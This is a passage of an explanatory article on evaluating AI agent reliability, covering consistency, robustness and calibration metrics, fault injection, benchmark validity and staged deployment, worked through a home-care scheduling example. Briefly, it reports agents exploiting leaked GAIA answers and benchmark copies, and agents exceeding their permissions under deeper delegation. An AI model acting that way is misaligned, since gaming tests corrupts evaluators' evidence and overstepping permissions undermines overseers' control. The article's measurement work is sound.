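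| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Success with injected faults ÷ normal success, capped at 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces | 0.82–1.00 |
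| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio after rewording the instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − mean of (confidence − outcome)² | 0.43–0.84 |
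| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity, counting only tasks with a broken rule | 0.39–0.88 |

To get these numbers, the researchers ran every task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. They also tested five rewordings of each task, including typing errors and abbreviations, and did separate runs with faults and with altered data formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. A language model, GPT-4o, then read the traces, listed broken rules and graded the severity of each violation.

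Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails. A nurse who has time to check only a few entries on the visit list needs discrimination more than calibration.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Safety has its own score:

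safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a broken rule) × (average severity when a rule is broken).

The paper leaves safety out of the overall average because an average hides rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and deletes a database on one task in a hundred. If the deletion has severity 1, the agent's safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, and including it would raise the overall average from 0.80 to about 0.85. The paper recommends treating safety as a hard limit that good scores elsewhere can't offset. The safety score still doesn't distinguish this agent from one that breaks a minor rule (severity 0.25) on 4% of tasks, which also gets 0.99.

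### What the 15 models scored

The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

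Across τ-bench and GAIA, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The paper concludes that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

Part of this contrast comes from the scales. The least accurate model scores high on reliability because it fails so consistently. Its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than most of the others. The best model falls 0.13 short of a perfect reliability score, 58% less than the worst model's 0.31, while its accuracy shortfall is 76% smaller. Reliability still lags, but by less than it appears from the raw ranges. The six most accurate models are also the six most reliable.

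That overlap arises partly because the Brier score depends on accuracy, although the paper describes its metrics as independent of it. A model that always states its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if it succeeds on half the tasks and 0.84 if it succeeds on 80%. The most accurate model in the tracker, at 80.0%, scored 0.81, lower than if it had stated 80% confidence on every task. Its discrimination was 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from random confidence.

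Discrimination, an agent's ability to tell its failures from its successes, is probably the most worrying result for anyone who hopes agents will flag their own mistakes. Newer models, especially Anthropic's, are much better calibrated, but on GAIA their discrimination has stagnated or got worse. On τ-bench it has generally improved, though most models' confidence was still almost useless for telling which answers were right.

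The consistency scores show that agents tend to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their traces harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. On safety, the newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

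Models coped well with technical faults and less well with reworded instructions, which the paper calls counterintuitive. The fault test may have been mild. A wrapper around each tool triggered a fault on 20% of calls, but in the paper's pseudocode it then retried up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases. If the experiments followed that code, only about 2% of the agent's calls failed, and a task with ten calls would usually have had no failures. Scores near 1 would then be weak evidence that the models handle faults well.

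### Corrections and doubts

The final version of the study added newer models, which showed the same general pattern. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Stronger models have appeared since May 2026, so the exact scores are probably out of date.

Princeton University also reports a corrected formula for outcome consistency. The preprint's version gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so older and newer figures aren't comparable. The new formula has a smaller, upward bias. With five runs per task, its expected value is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/5. On average, Agent B would score about 0.49 instead of 0.36, and an agent that tossed a coin would score 0.2 instead of 0. More runs per task would reduce this bias.

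The researchers also found leaks in the GAIA tests. The folder the agent could access contained a file with the right answers, file paths revealed the name of the benchmark, and many agents went straight to websites that host copies of it. They fixed all three leaks before the final runs.

In *New Paper*, a post about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list reasons they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Reliability might also stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, though they think high-stakes unsupervised work would need 99.9% to 99.999%. And progress on reliability, though slower than on accuracy, isn't necessarily slow, since a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect progress to follow that line, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to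 99%.

### Failures need a denominator

Reliability engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The Princeton framework doesn't estimate that probability, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure for AI agents or which tasks and conditions to expect.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want engineers to settle those questions for each system before they claim anything about it. A claim of reliability, on their view, needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact configuration in use. They accept the four Princeton dimensions and add two for systems that act or keep memories:

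- *Recoverability* is whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Its measures include the average time to detect a failure and the average time to repair it.
- *Governability* is whether people can audit and constrain a system's decisions over time, including whether they can trace where data came from and delete data when they must.

Two home-care networks with the same error rate can differ greatly in recoverability. If one network notices a wrongly postponed visit within an hour and the other takes three days, the second network's patients are in much more danger. Governability would cover how hard it is to withdraw the word "stable" from every record it was copied into.

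A test of recoverability has to interrupt the system while it works. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) kills an agent's software, or causes read and write errors, at chosen points. An action is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is true of cancelling a visit but not of phoning a patient. The study fixes the model's proposed actions before injecting any fault, then examines the target database and the agent's stored state, so that it tests the software's ability to recover separately from the model's ability to reason. Even if every home-care booking were idempotent, a restarted agent might still act as if it hadn't yet told the nurse when it already had.

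Pan and colleagues also insist on recording *exposure*, the amount of use during which failures could occur. They illustrate it with Californian records of self-driving test cars leaving autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 such events and Zoox had 58, but Zoox's rate per thousand miles was about seven times as high (0.593 against 0.083). For an AI agent, exposure might be hours of work or the number of tool calls. Without that figure, a buyer can learn almost nothing from a supplier's report of twelve incidents in a year.

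Failures also come in clusters, which makes trends look more certain than they are. Once the analysis allowed for clustering, an apparent fall of about 2% a month in Waymo's rate was indistinguishable from no change. A faulty batch of heart sensors would have the same effect on the home-care figures, because ten bad lists from one batch in one week are closer to a single failure than to ten.

These methods are old, and the car data don't cover language models or networks of agents. Pan and colleagues say that equivalent records for agents hardly exist, because incident registries collect accounts of failures without recording how much the agents were used, and benchmarks use simulated tasks. Their proposal is therefore best read as a description of the evidence that still needs to be collected.

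### Evaluating the people and surroundings too

A nurse who phones every patient before postponing a visit makes the home-care network safer without changing its software. None of the twelve metrics would measure this improvement. *Socio‐Technical Risk‐Informed AI‐Driven Automation Trustworthiness Evaluation (ST‐RATE)* (Khalid, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that would. They designed it for nuclear power plants, where failure data are scarce and regulators set limits on risk.

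The ST-RATE method starts with thresholds that operators, managers and regulators agree on, such as a maximum yearly frequency of fires that damage the reactor core. Engineers then build a joint simulation of the people, the AI system and the physical events around them. For an AI system that watches for fires, the simulation would include the lighting, the spread of the fire and the responders' behaviour. The engineers draw thousands of scenarios from probability distributions, including rare ones that were not in the AI's training data, and compare the spread of results with the thresholds.

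The system's level of trustworthiness for that use is the probability that its results meet the threshold, reported with the uncertainty about that probability. The system counts as fully trustworthy if all the results meet the threshold and untrustworthy if none do. Suppose the home-care service accepts at most one urgent patient in a thousand waiting more than a day. If 9,200 of 10,000 simulated months meet that limit, the network's trustworthiness is 92%. The service could raise the figure by improving the risk model or by having nurses make more phone calls, and could use the simulation to compare the two options.

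Khalid and colleagues define trustworthiness as a degree of confidence, so the figure can change when engineers learn more, even if the system stays the same. The figure is therefore closer to an estimate of what Ferrario calls the actual level of trustworthiness, and its accuracy depends on the simulation. If the home-care simulation did not include undated readings, it could return 100% for a network that fails whenever one arrives.

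So far ST-RATE is a concept. Its demonstration on an automated fire watch is in a companion paper that was still under revision when the method appeared in October 2026.

### Injecting faults between components

The Princeton tests treat an agent as one unit and don't cover failures that spread between agents, a topic left for future research. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) warns that such failures are hard to detect or attribute. To measure how these failures spread, researchers have to corrupt the messages between components and track the effects.

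Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test, reported in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks in five domains, using three models and three arrangements of the agents (flat, sequential and hierarchical). Software between the agents dropped, delayed, duplicated, reordered or corrupted messages, without changing the models. It could interfere when one agent requested an action, when a result came back, or when an agent passed its evidence to the agent that would check it or decide.

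The fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of these runs failed. However, 1,457 runs succeeded even though the fault had visibly affected later steps.

Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% occurred without any immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when the fault removed part of a message's content. A message with a missing field can still look normal, as the undated heart reading did.

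This may help explain why the Princeton models seemed so robust to faults. In that test, 90% of the faults were timeouts, server errors, refused connections and rate limits, all of which make it obvious that the call failed. The other 10% were truncated, malformed and empty responses. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) separates the two kinds more clearly, because its software either returns an error message or silently modifies the tool's response. It also varies the faults and the wording of the task together, so it can detect an agent that copes with either problem alone but not with both. Its main grid is small, though, with 20 tasks and two trials per setting. Agent B would look consistent 68% of the time, because it would give the same result in both trials that often.

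In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the arrangement of the agents strongly affected how many tasks they completed under communication faults. Flat teams completed 53.0%, sequential teams 3.3% and hierarchical teams 3.2%. Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came from faults that blocked the handover of evidence, where they succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the others. When faults occurred at either of the other two stages, success rates differed by less than 0.7 percentage points.

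Losing a message did less harm in a flat team than in a chain, because the agent that made the decision often had another way to get the evidence. In a chain, the lost message was the only copy. On the cases shared across arrangements and models, switching to the flat arrangement fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while switching to a different model fixed 0.2% to 4.5%. A company is therefore unlikely to fix many of these failures by buying a better model.

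Zhou and colleagues also measured the limit of adding extra routes. They could recover evidence as long as one path to it was unaffected, but not when the same fault reached every path. A direct route for the time of each heart reading would therefore not help if the reading left the sensor without a time.

### Making fault tests comparable

Where researchers inject a fault affects what they measure. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks through different kinds of interface, injects faults into the equipment beneath all the interfaces. If the test software instead declared that "operation X fails" at one interface, it would either bypass any protection that interface offers or build that protection into the test. *ANI-Gamut* also replays the same random faults for every interface, so that none faces easier faults by chance. By this standard, a wrapper that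 retries failed calls for the agent mixes the wrapper's resilience into the agent's score.

Researchers also need to know for certain which faults they introduced. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects faults into five agent systems, at the points where an agent calls a tool, a model, a safety check or another agent. The faults include timeouts, delays of about 15 seconds, corrupted tool outputs and tasks sent to the wrong agent. Each time a fault occurs, the software records its type and location separately from the ordinary logs. Researchers can then use this record to score attempts to find the fault from those logs. When the home-care service removes the timestamps from a test patient's readings to measure how soon a warning appears, it could also ask its engineers to find the cause.

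A benchmark that measures only task completion can miss what a network does wrong. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents exceeded their permissions more often as delegation grew deeper, and in some hierarchies this happened even as they completed more tasks. They suggest recording how many steps an error travels, how many components it reaches, whether it grows as it spreads, how much the network depends on one central agent, and how often the network recovers from each type of failure. With these measures, a sensor error that changed fifty visits would score differently from one that changed none, even though both began with one bad reading.

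### Replacing a component

Pan and colleagues, like Dykstra, want the affected parts retested after any change to a model, prompt, tool or policy. This is sensible, but fault-injection benchmarks mostly compare fixed systems. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes fairly close to testing such a change, since it swaps models inside the same arrangement. But its figure of 0.2% to 4.5% counts only the failures that a new model repaired, and someone planning an upgrade also needs to know how many successes the new model would turn into failures.

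A service could measure both by replaying old cases. Suppose the home-care network produced the right result for 950 of 1,000 past cases, and a new language model fixes 30 of the failures but breaks 20 of the successes. Average success rises from 95% to 96%, but 20 patients who used to get the right visit no longer do, perhaps because the scheduling agent misreads the new model's wording. The service would probably upgrade because of the higher average, and its engineers could use the 20 cases to decide what to fix first.

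Inconsistency complicates the comparison. If agent B ran the same tasks twice with no update, 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the results would change between runs. The service therefore also has to replay the old version twice to see how many changes to expect from chance. It should replay the whole network, not only the new component, because the fault may appear in a component that nobody changed.

### Measuring failures that occur together

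Because components can fail on the same runs, Pan and colleagues ask for evidence from the components running together rather than a product of their separate scores. The basic measurement is to record which components did their job on each run and compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if failures were independent.

Joint failures are rare, so it takes many runs to detect whether components tend to fail together. If two components each fail on 5% of runs, both will fail on 0.25% of runs if their failures are independent, and on about 1.7% if their failures have a correlation of 0.3. Over 100 runs, that is an average of less than one joint failure compared with about two, which is too small a difference to detect reliably. Over 1,000 runs, it is two or three compared with about 17. Five runs per task, as in the Princeton protocol, might be enough with 200 tasks, but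 only if those tasks resemble the network's real work.

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something that two components share, such as the data feed, the language model or the clock, and count how many components go wrong. This can be faster than waiting for the two to fail together. In the home-care network, engineers might stop the clock on one test sensor and count how many of the later components treat its old reading as current. Only records from real use would show how often clocks stop.

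## Whether a benchmark result holds for a network in use

Suppose the home-care service has tested its network with repeated runs, reworded instructions and injected faults, and the visit list was right 80% of the time. Before nurses rely on that figure, the service needs to know how much it would change in a second test and whether the test resembled the network's real work.

### Three questions about one score

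*Reliability* here means that the system consistently produces correct lists. *Measurement reliability* is a property of the test, and is high if repeating the test gives nearly the same score. *Validity* is a property of the conclusion drawn from the score, and is high if the score supports that conclusion. A supplier that calls its results "reliable" could mean any of these.

An erratic network can get a very stable score. If each list independently has an 80% chance of being right, about 95% of tests with 1,000 lists will give a score between 77.5% and 82.5%. The test measures the network's success rate precisely, but nobody can predict whether tomorrow's list will be right. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while leaving out much of what it is supposed to measure. If all 1,000 test readings had timestamps, the service could repeat the test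 every week and never learn how the network handles a reading without one.

Whether variation between runs counts as noise depends on the question. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, compared sources of variation in scores from a language-model judge. Differences between repeated conversations on the same scenario accounted for 40.4% to 80.4% of the variance, and the judge's own inconsistency for 5.5% to 37.5%. *EVA-Bench* counts only the judge's share as measurement noise, since the agents behaved differently each time. This is reasonable for someone studying consistency, but a buyer who sees one conversation per scenario and wants to know which agent is better has to treat the differences between conversations as noise too.

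This noise can be large. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which tested differently configured agents on four tasks, 42% of the combinations finished the task in some runs but not in others. Among genuine attempts, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and repeating the same configuration produced the other 53.9%. The first share, written as 0.461, is also the measurement reliability of a single run, on a scale where 1 means no noise. Averaging k runs raises a reliability of ρ to

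ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Three runs would give about 0.72 and ten about 0.90.

### Content, construct and external validity

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish several kinds of validity in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from the Gradient Institute in Australia. Three of these kinds matter most here.

| Kind | Question | A home-care test that fails |
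|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Every test reading has a timestamp |
| Construct validity | Does the test measure what it is supposed to measure? | The service measures care for urgent patients by the share of listed visits that happen on time, so an urgent patient missing from the list doesn't lower the score |
| External validity | Does the result carry over to other settings? | Hospital staff fit the sensors during the test, but patients at home fit their own |

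The guide also covers *criterion validity* (whether a score agrees with an accepted standard or with later outcomes) and *consequential validity* (the effects of acting on the result). The categories overlap. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats construct validity as the overall question and content validity as part of the evidence for it.

A benchmark with poor construct validity can give passing scores to an agent that does nothing. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten well-known agent benchmarks. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks, presumably because the right response to many requests was to leave the booking alone. Similarly, if 70% of the patients in a home-care test need no change to their visits, a scheduling agent that never changes anything scores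 70%.

Many benchmarks also replace the user with a language model. Caban cites an experiment in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulated user. Compared with tests on real people, the simulations made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Even perfect agreement among several judges of these conversations would not correct that distortion.

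Caban proposes that these losses multiply. If a test keeps 70% of its validity when someone writes the tasks, 80% when a model simulates the users and 75% when a judge scores the results, at most 42% remains. The warning is sensible, but the number means little because people don't know how to measure validity in percentages. Caban calls the formula a conceptual bound, not a theorem. It also assumes that the losses are independent, like the earlier calculation for four components that each work 95% of the time.

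### Splitting the variation in scores

*Generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, splits the variation in scores by source. Suppose the home-care service compares several networks by giving them the same patients and having the same nurses judge the lists.

| Source of variation | Home-care example | Can it change the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or network | One network is better for most patients and in most judges' opinion | Yes, and it should |
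| Task | Some patients are difficult for every network | No |
| Judge | One nurse marks every list harshly | No |
| Agent and task together | One network does well only when readings arrive regularly | Yes |
| Agent and judge together | One nurse prefers one network's style | Yes |
| Run | A network produces different lists from the same readings | Yes |

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the reliability of a ranking. It was written for people taking tests, but it works the same way for agents:

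reliability = A / (A + AT/t + AJ/j + R/(t·j)).

A is the variance from lasting differences between agents. AT is the variance from agents doing better on some tasks than others, AJ is the variance from judges favouring particular agents, and R is all remaining variance, including differences between runs. The test uses t tasks and j judges.

If A = 4, AT = 12, AJ = 2 and R = 24, the reliability with 30 tasks and one judge is 4/(4 + 0.4 + 2 + 0.8), or about 0.56. Adding more tasks could raise it to at most 0.67, because more tasks don't reduce the effect of the judge's preferences. Adding a second judge raises it to 0.69 with the same 30 tasks.

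Real benchmarks show the same effect. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), two judges and 30 items beat one judge with any number of items on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, AlpacaEval 2, a single judge needed 153 items to match them. Differences between systems accounted for only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance in scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, two widely used tests of chat models. Asking the same judge again doesn't solve this, because agreement between repeated runs of one judging model with one prompt is not evidence about other models or prompts (*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 2026).

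The choice of test tasks can determine which network scores higher. Pan and colleagues cite Vasundra Srinivasan's *Deployment Decision Reliability* (2026), which applies generalizability theory to deciding how large a test of agents on long tasks needs to be. The method can show that an apparent difference between agents comes from how well each agent suits particular tasks. Suppose network A is right for 95% of patients with regular readings and 60% of those with irregular ones, while network B is right for 90% and 80%. If 10% of the test patients have irregular readings, A scores higher, by 91.5% to 89%. If 30% do, B scores higher, by 87% to 84.5%. A home-care service should therefore choose according to how many of its own patients have irregular readings. Pan and colleagues add that rankings and decisions to deploy vary with the difficulty of the tasks, the software environment, the judge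 and how testers choose which tasks to hold back.

### Ranking models and ranking whole systems

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. It distinguished the language model from its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and turns its words into actions. On nine benchmarks, rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the models themselves had reliabilities between 0.148 and 0.841.

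A model that does well in one scaffold may do badly in another. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match between two scaffolds. The figure was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the Online-Mind2Web model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

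These estimates are uncertain because each of the nine benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, agreement between scaffolds could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.577. But the practical advice to spread tasks over several benchmarks seems sound. With the same total number of tasks, using nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of roughly 0.71 for $8,144, while running every task cost more than $47,000.

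Safety rankings may be even less dependable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models across four scaffolds and four benchmarks, and estimated a reliability of 0.251 with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. With so few models, the interval is too wide to show whether the ranking is nearly worthless or very good. A home-care service that picked "the safest model" from such a table would be choosing mostly by which tests the table happened to include. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) concludes that on ordinary leaderboards, too, close ranks often don't establish which of two agents is better.

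The scores can also be unreliable even when the ranking is reliable. A harsh judge lowers every network's score equally without changing their order, but the service needs accurate scores to know how many patients will get the wrong visit. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they examined.

### Judges who shift with the system

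Even an unchanged judge can make an upgrade look better than it is. In an exploratory analysis, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that language-model judges wrongly accepted more failures from stronger agents, apparently because those failures were more convincing. One GPT-4o judge accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed attempts, depending on the agent. Suppose a network produces a correct list 80% of the time both before and after an upgrade, and the judge accepts every correct list. If the judge used to accept 5% of wrong lists and now accepts 18%, the score rises from 81% to 83.6% with no improvement for patients.

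Human judges vary too. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied 2,611 real interviews conducted by an AI agent. Two reviewers who rated the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The agent's adjusted reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026, less than the gap between the two reviewers. A change in the mix of reviewers had partly hidden this improvement. A service that replaces its reviewing nurse halfway through the year could easily make the opposite mistake and interpret the new nurse's leniency as an improvement in the network.

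### What reviews of benchmarks found

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise AI benchmarks. It groups the problems into nine areas, from poor documentation of datasets to commercial pressure and the gaming of results. The most important criticism for networks is that most benchmarks test a model once on a fixed set of inputs, which can't show how the model interacts with people and other technical systems over time.

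A one-time test of the home-care network might present 1,000 readings and compare each list with the right answer. In use, today's list affects tomorrow's readings, because a nurse who visits may change a patient's medicine. Nurses may also stop phoning patients if they learn that the list is usually right, and errors that used to be harmless then become dangerous.

The review collects objections to benchmarks but doesn't show how many benchmarks have these problems. It started from one well-known critical paper, followed citations from there, and deliberately left out papers that merely introduced or used benchmarks, so its sample naturally contains a lot of criticism.

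Bean and colleagues give better evidence about how common the weaknesses are. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each article.

| Finding | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
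| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Among the articles with a definition, 47.8% used one that other researchers would dispute. Articles also often used convenience samples. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. A home-care test built from a hospital's tidiest records would have the same weakness.

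These figures are only moderately reliable. For the 46 articles that each had two expert reviewers, agreement between the reviewers averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An article without a statistical test may also still describe a good benchmark. The articles date from 2024 or earlier, before most agent benchmarks existed.

Later work has started to turn the advice into measurements. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two checks. Tests of the same ability should give related results (*convergent validity*), and tests of different abilities should be distinguishable (*discriminant validity*). *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) is a preliminary study of construct validity in benchmarks for coding agents. Hardy and colleagues tried a convergent check using four benchmarks they had left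 out. Their adjusted estimates of model ability had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with these benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for plain average scores. Three of those comparisons had only six or seven models.

### Component scores and the assembled network

The argument that component benchmarks can't vouch for a network has three steps:

1. A test result supports conclusions only about conditions like those in the test.
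2. In a network, a component works on other components' outputs, and other components act on what it produces. A component benchmark normally includes neither.
3. These connections affect whether the network succeeds.

The third step has strong support. Changing the order of agents changed loan approvals in experiments by Bajaj and colleagues, and changing the scaffold changed how models ranked in the data Hardy and colleagues analysed. The second step is easier to dispute, because a supplier could test its risk model on real readings from the sensor, including undated ones. But that test still wouldn't show what the language model and the scheduling agent do with the risk model's scores.

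Component benchmarks remain useful for rejecting components. If a language model leaves urgent symptoms out of summaries even when its input is perfect, it will probably do so in the network as well.

The service could connect the four components and test them together in a controlled setting. This would answer most of the argument, since the service would be testing the network it wants to know about. The reliable rankings of complete systems are also encouraging. But the controlled setting must still resemble real use, and a test of the whole network can omit undated readings as easily as a test of one component.

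### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues accept that no test before deployment can settle this, and recommend four stages that gradually increase exposure to harm. If results from a later stage contradict those from an earlier one, the organisation should find out why before going further. The home-care service might do the following.

| Stage | What the service does | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
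| Simulation and probing | Runs the network on invented patients for many simulated weeks | Faults that nobody thought to include |
| Sandbox | Sends copies of real readings through the network, but keeps its lists from the nurses | How nurses and patients respond |
| Pilot | Uses the lists for 30 patients, with a phone call before any postponement | Failures that the phone calls prevent |
| Full use with monitoring | Uses the lists for everyone, keeps logs and lets nurses report errors | Rare failures, until one happens |

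Simulation over many rounds partly answers the objection to one-time tests. An agent's decisions depend on earlier messages and events, so its behaviour in the tenth week may differ from its behaviour on the first day. Reid and colleagues want testers to simulate the surroundings, communication channels and safeguards as well as the agents, and to repeat each simulation because the results vary. Testers should also introduce problems deliberately. In the guide's supply-chain example, they plant one misread order figure in a sandbox, measure how much money the mistake costs further along the chain, and time how long a manager takes to trace it.

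Simulations may still be too short, offer the agents too few tools, or give them tidier information than they will get in use. To allow for this, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If 0.5% of simulated lists are wrong and the factor is 4, the service should plan for 2% to be wrong in use. The factor is a judgement about how realistic the simulation is, so the 2% estimate depends on that judgement being sound.

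Multiplying the simulated failure rate by four also doesn't work when the simulation produces no failures, because the result is still zero. It is better to multiply the highest failure rate that the data can't rule out. With no failures in 1,000 independent runs, that rate is about 0.3% at 95% confidence, and multiplying it by four gives about 1.2%. Even this estimate covers only the types of case in the simulation, and no factor can correct for omitted types such as undated readings.

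The pilot has a different weakness, which Reid and colleagues recognise. People usually supervise a pilot more closely than the final system, which can hide failures. If nurses phone every patient before postponing a visit, their calls may prevent any harm even when the network makes dangerous lists. The service should therefore count how often a call changed the list, as well as how many patients came to harm.

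*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and predictability before an agent leaves a sandboxed pilot. It also warns that managers could use these scores to justify a premature launch if they treat them as sufficient. Staged testing carries the same risk. Reid and colleagues illustrate their toolkit with invented examples, so it remains unknown how many failures the four stages would catch in practice.

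### Updates and new partners

Staged testing produces evidence about one configuration. If somebody rewords an agent's instructions or gives it a new tool, Reid and colleagues say, "one is effectively testing a different agent". They also want the organisation to recheck any language-model judge against human ratings after a meaningful change to the network.

Repeating every test after each change would soon become impossible. If each of the four home-care components changes once a month, the network changes 48 times a year, and a two-week pilot after every change would take 96 weeks. A practical service would probably repeat the simulation and sandbox stages automatically after every change, and run a new pilot only when a change affects the results or what an agent is allowed to do. This is a compromise, because the stages that are easiest to repeat provide the least information about nurses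 and patients.

Repeating a test only after announced updates isn't enough either, because the service would miss changes in reliability between them. The reliability of the agent that Zhang and Esposito studied also changed materially between the updates in its change log. The cause could have been the people it interviewed, an unlogged change or something else.

New partners create a bigger gap between the benchmark and the network in use. Reid and colleagues limit their guide to *governed* networks, in which one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. They advise simulating agents exactly as they will run, which requires the tester to see each agent's instructions and choose its model version. The home-care network has components from four companies, so the service may be unable to do either. A supplier could change its model overnight, or keep its agent's instructions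 secret for commercial reasons. The companies may also have conflicting interests, which Reid and colleagues leave to future work.

The service could ask each partner for a test copy of its component, advance notice of changes and permission to run joint fault tests. For a fixed group of four, this would restore much of the control that staged testing needs. It works less well in an open market. If each of the four roles has five possible suppliers, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible networks, and a sixth supplier for one role adds another 125. The service can test the few combinations it plans to use, but nobody can pilot every possible network.

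### What evaluation standards offer

A small home-care service can't design all these tests itself, and suppliers would struggle to satisfy a different test for every customer. MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation with more than 125 members, wants to provide common tests. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set broad objectives, as in ISO/IEC 42001, and MLCommons turns them into specific measurements. Its AILuminate benchmarks cover the security and product safety of generative AI, and it contributes to ISO's 42119 series on AI testing. MLCommons argues that developers must keep measuring their systems because the same input can produce different outputs.

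Shared benchmarks can make measurements more reliable by fixing the tasks and the scoring, and they let a buyer compare suppliers. They don't establish that the results are valid for a particular use. The home-care service could learn something about the language model's safety from a good AILuminate result, but not whether the model's summaries preserve the time of a reading.

MLCommons compares its work to the crash tests that helped raise the share of five-star cars in one large market to over 86%. The comparison fairly illustrates how public scores can motivate manufacturers, but a car changes little after its test, while the home-care network might change 48 times in the following year.

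A standard can also specify how to build a test instead of supplying one. Pan and colleagues describe the TEVV-Athlon framework, a 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its four stages are to state the objectives, construct evaluations for the particular context, apply the measurements, and question the resulting evidence. This approach suits a network better, because the home-care service could write a test that includes undated readings. It also demands more of the service, which would have to know its own risks well enough to write the test.

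Standards for the connections between components might be a useful middle course. They could require every supplier to show what its component does when a reading has no date, a message arrives twice or a field is empty. The suppliers could run these tests separately and publish comparable results, and the service could then concentrate its own testing on the combination it has chosen. (Who should certify the results is a separate question.)

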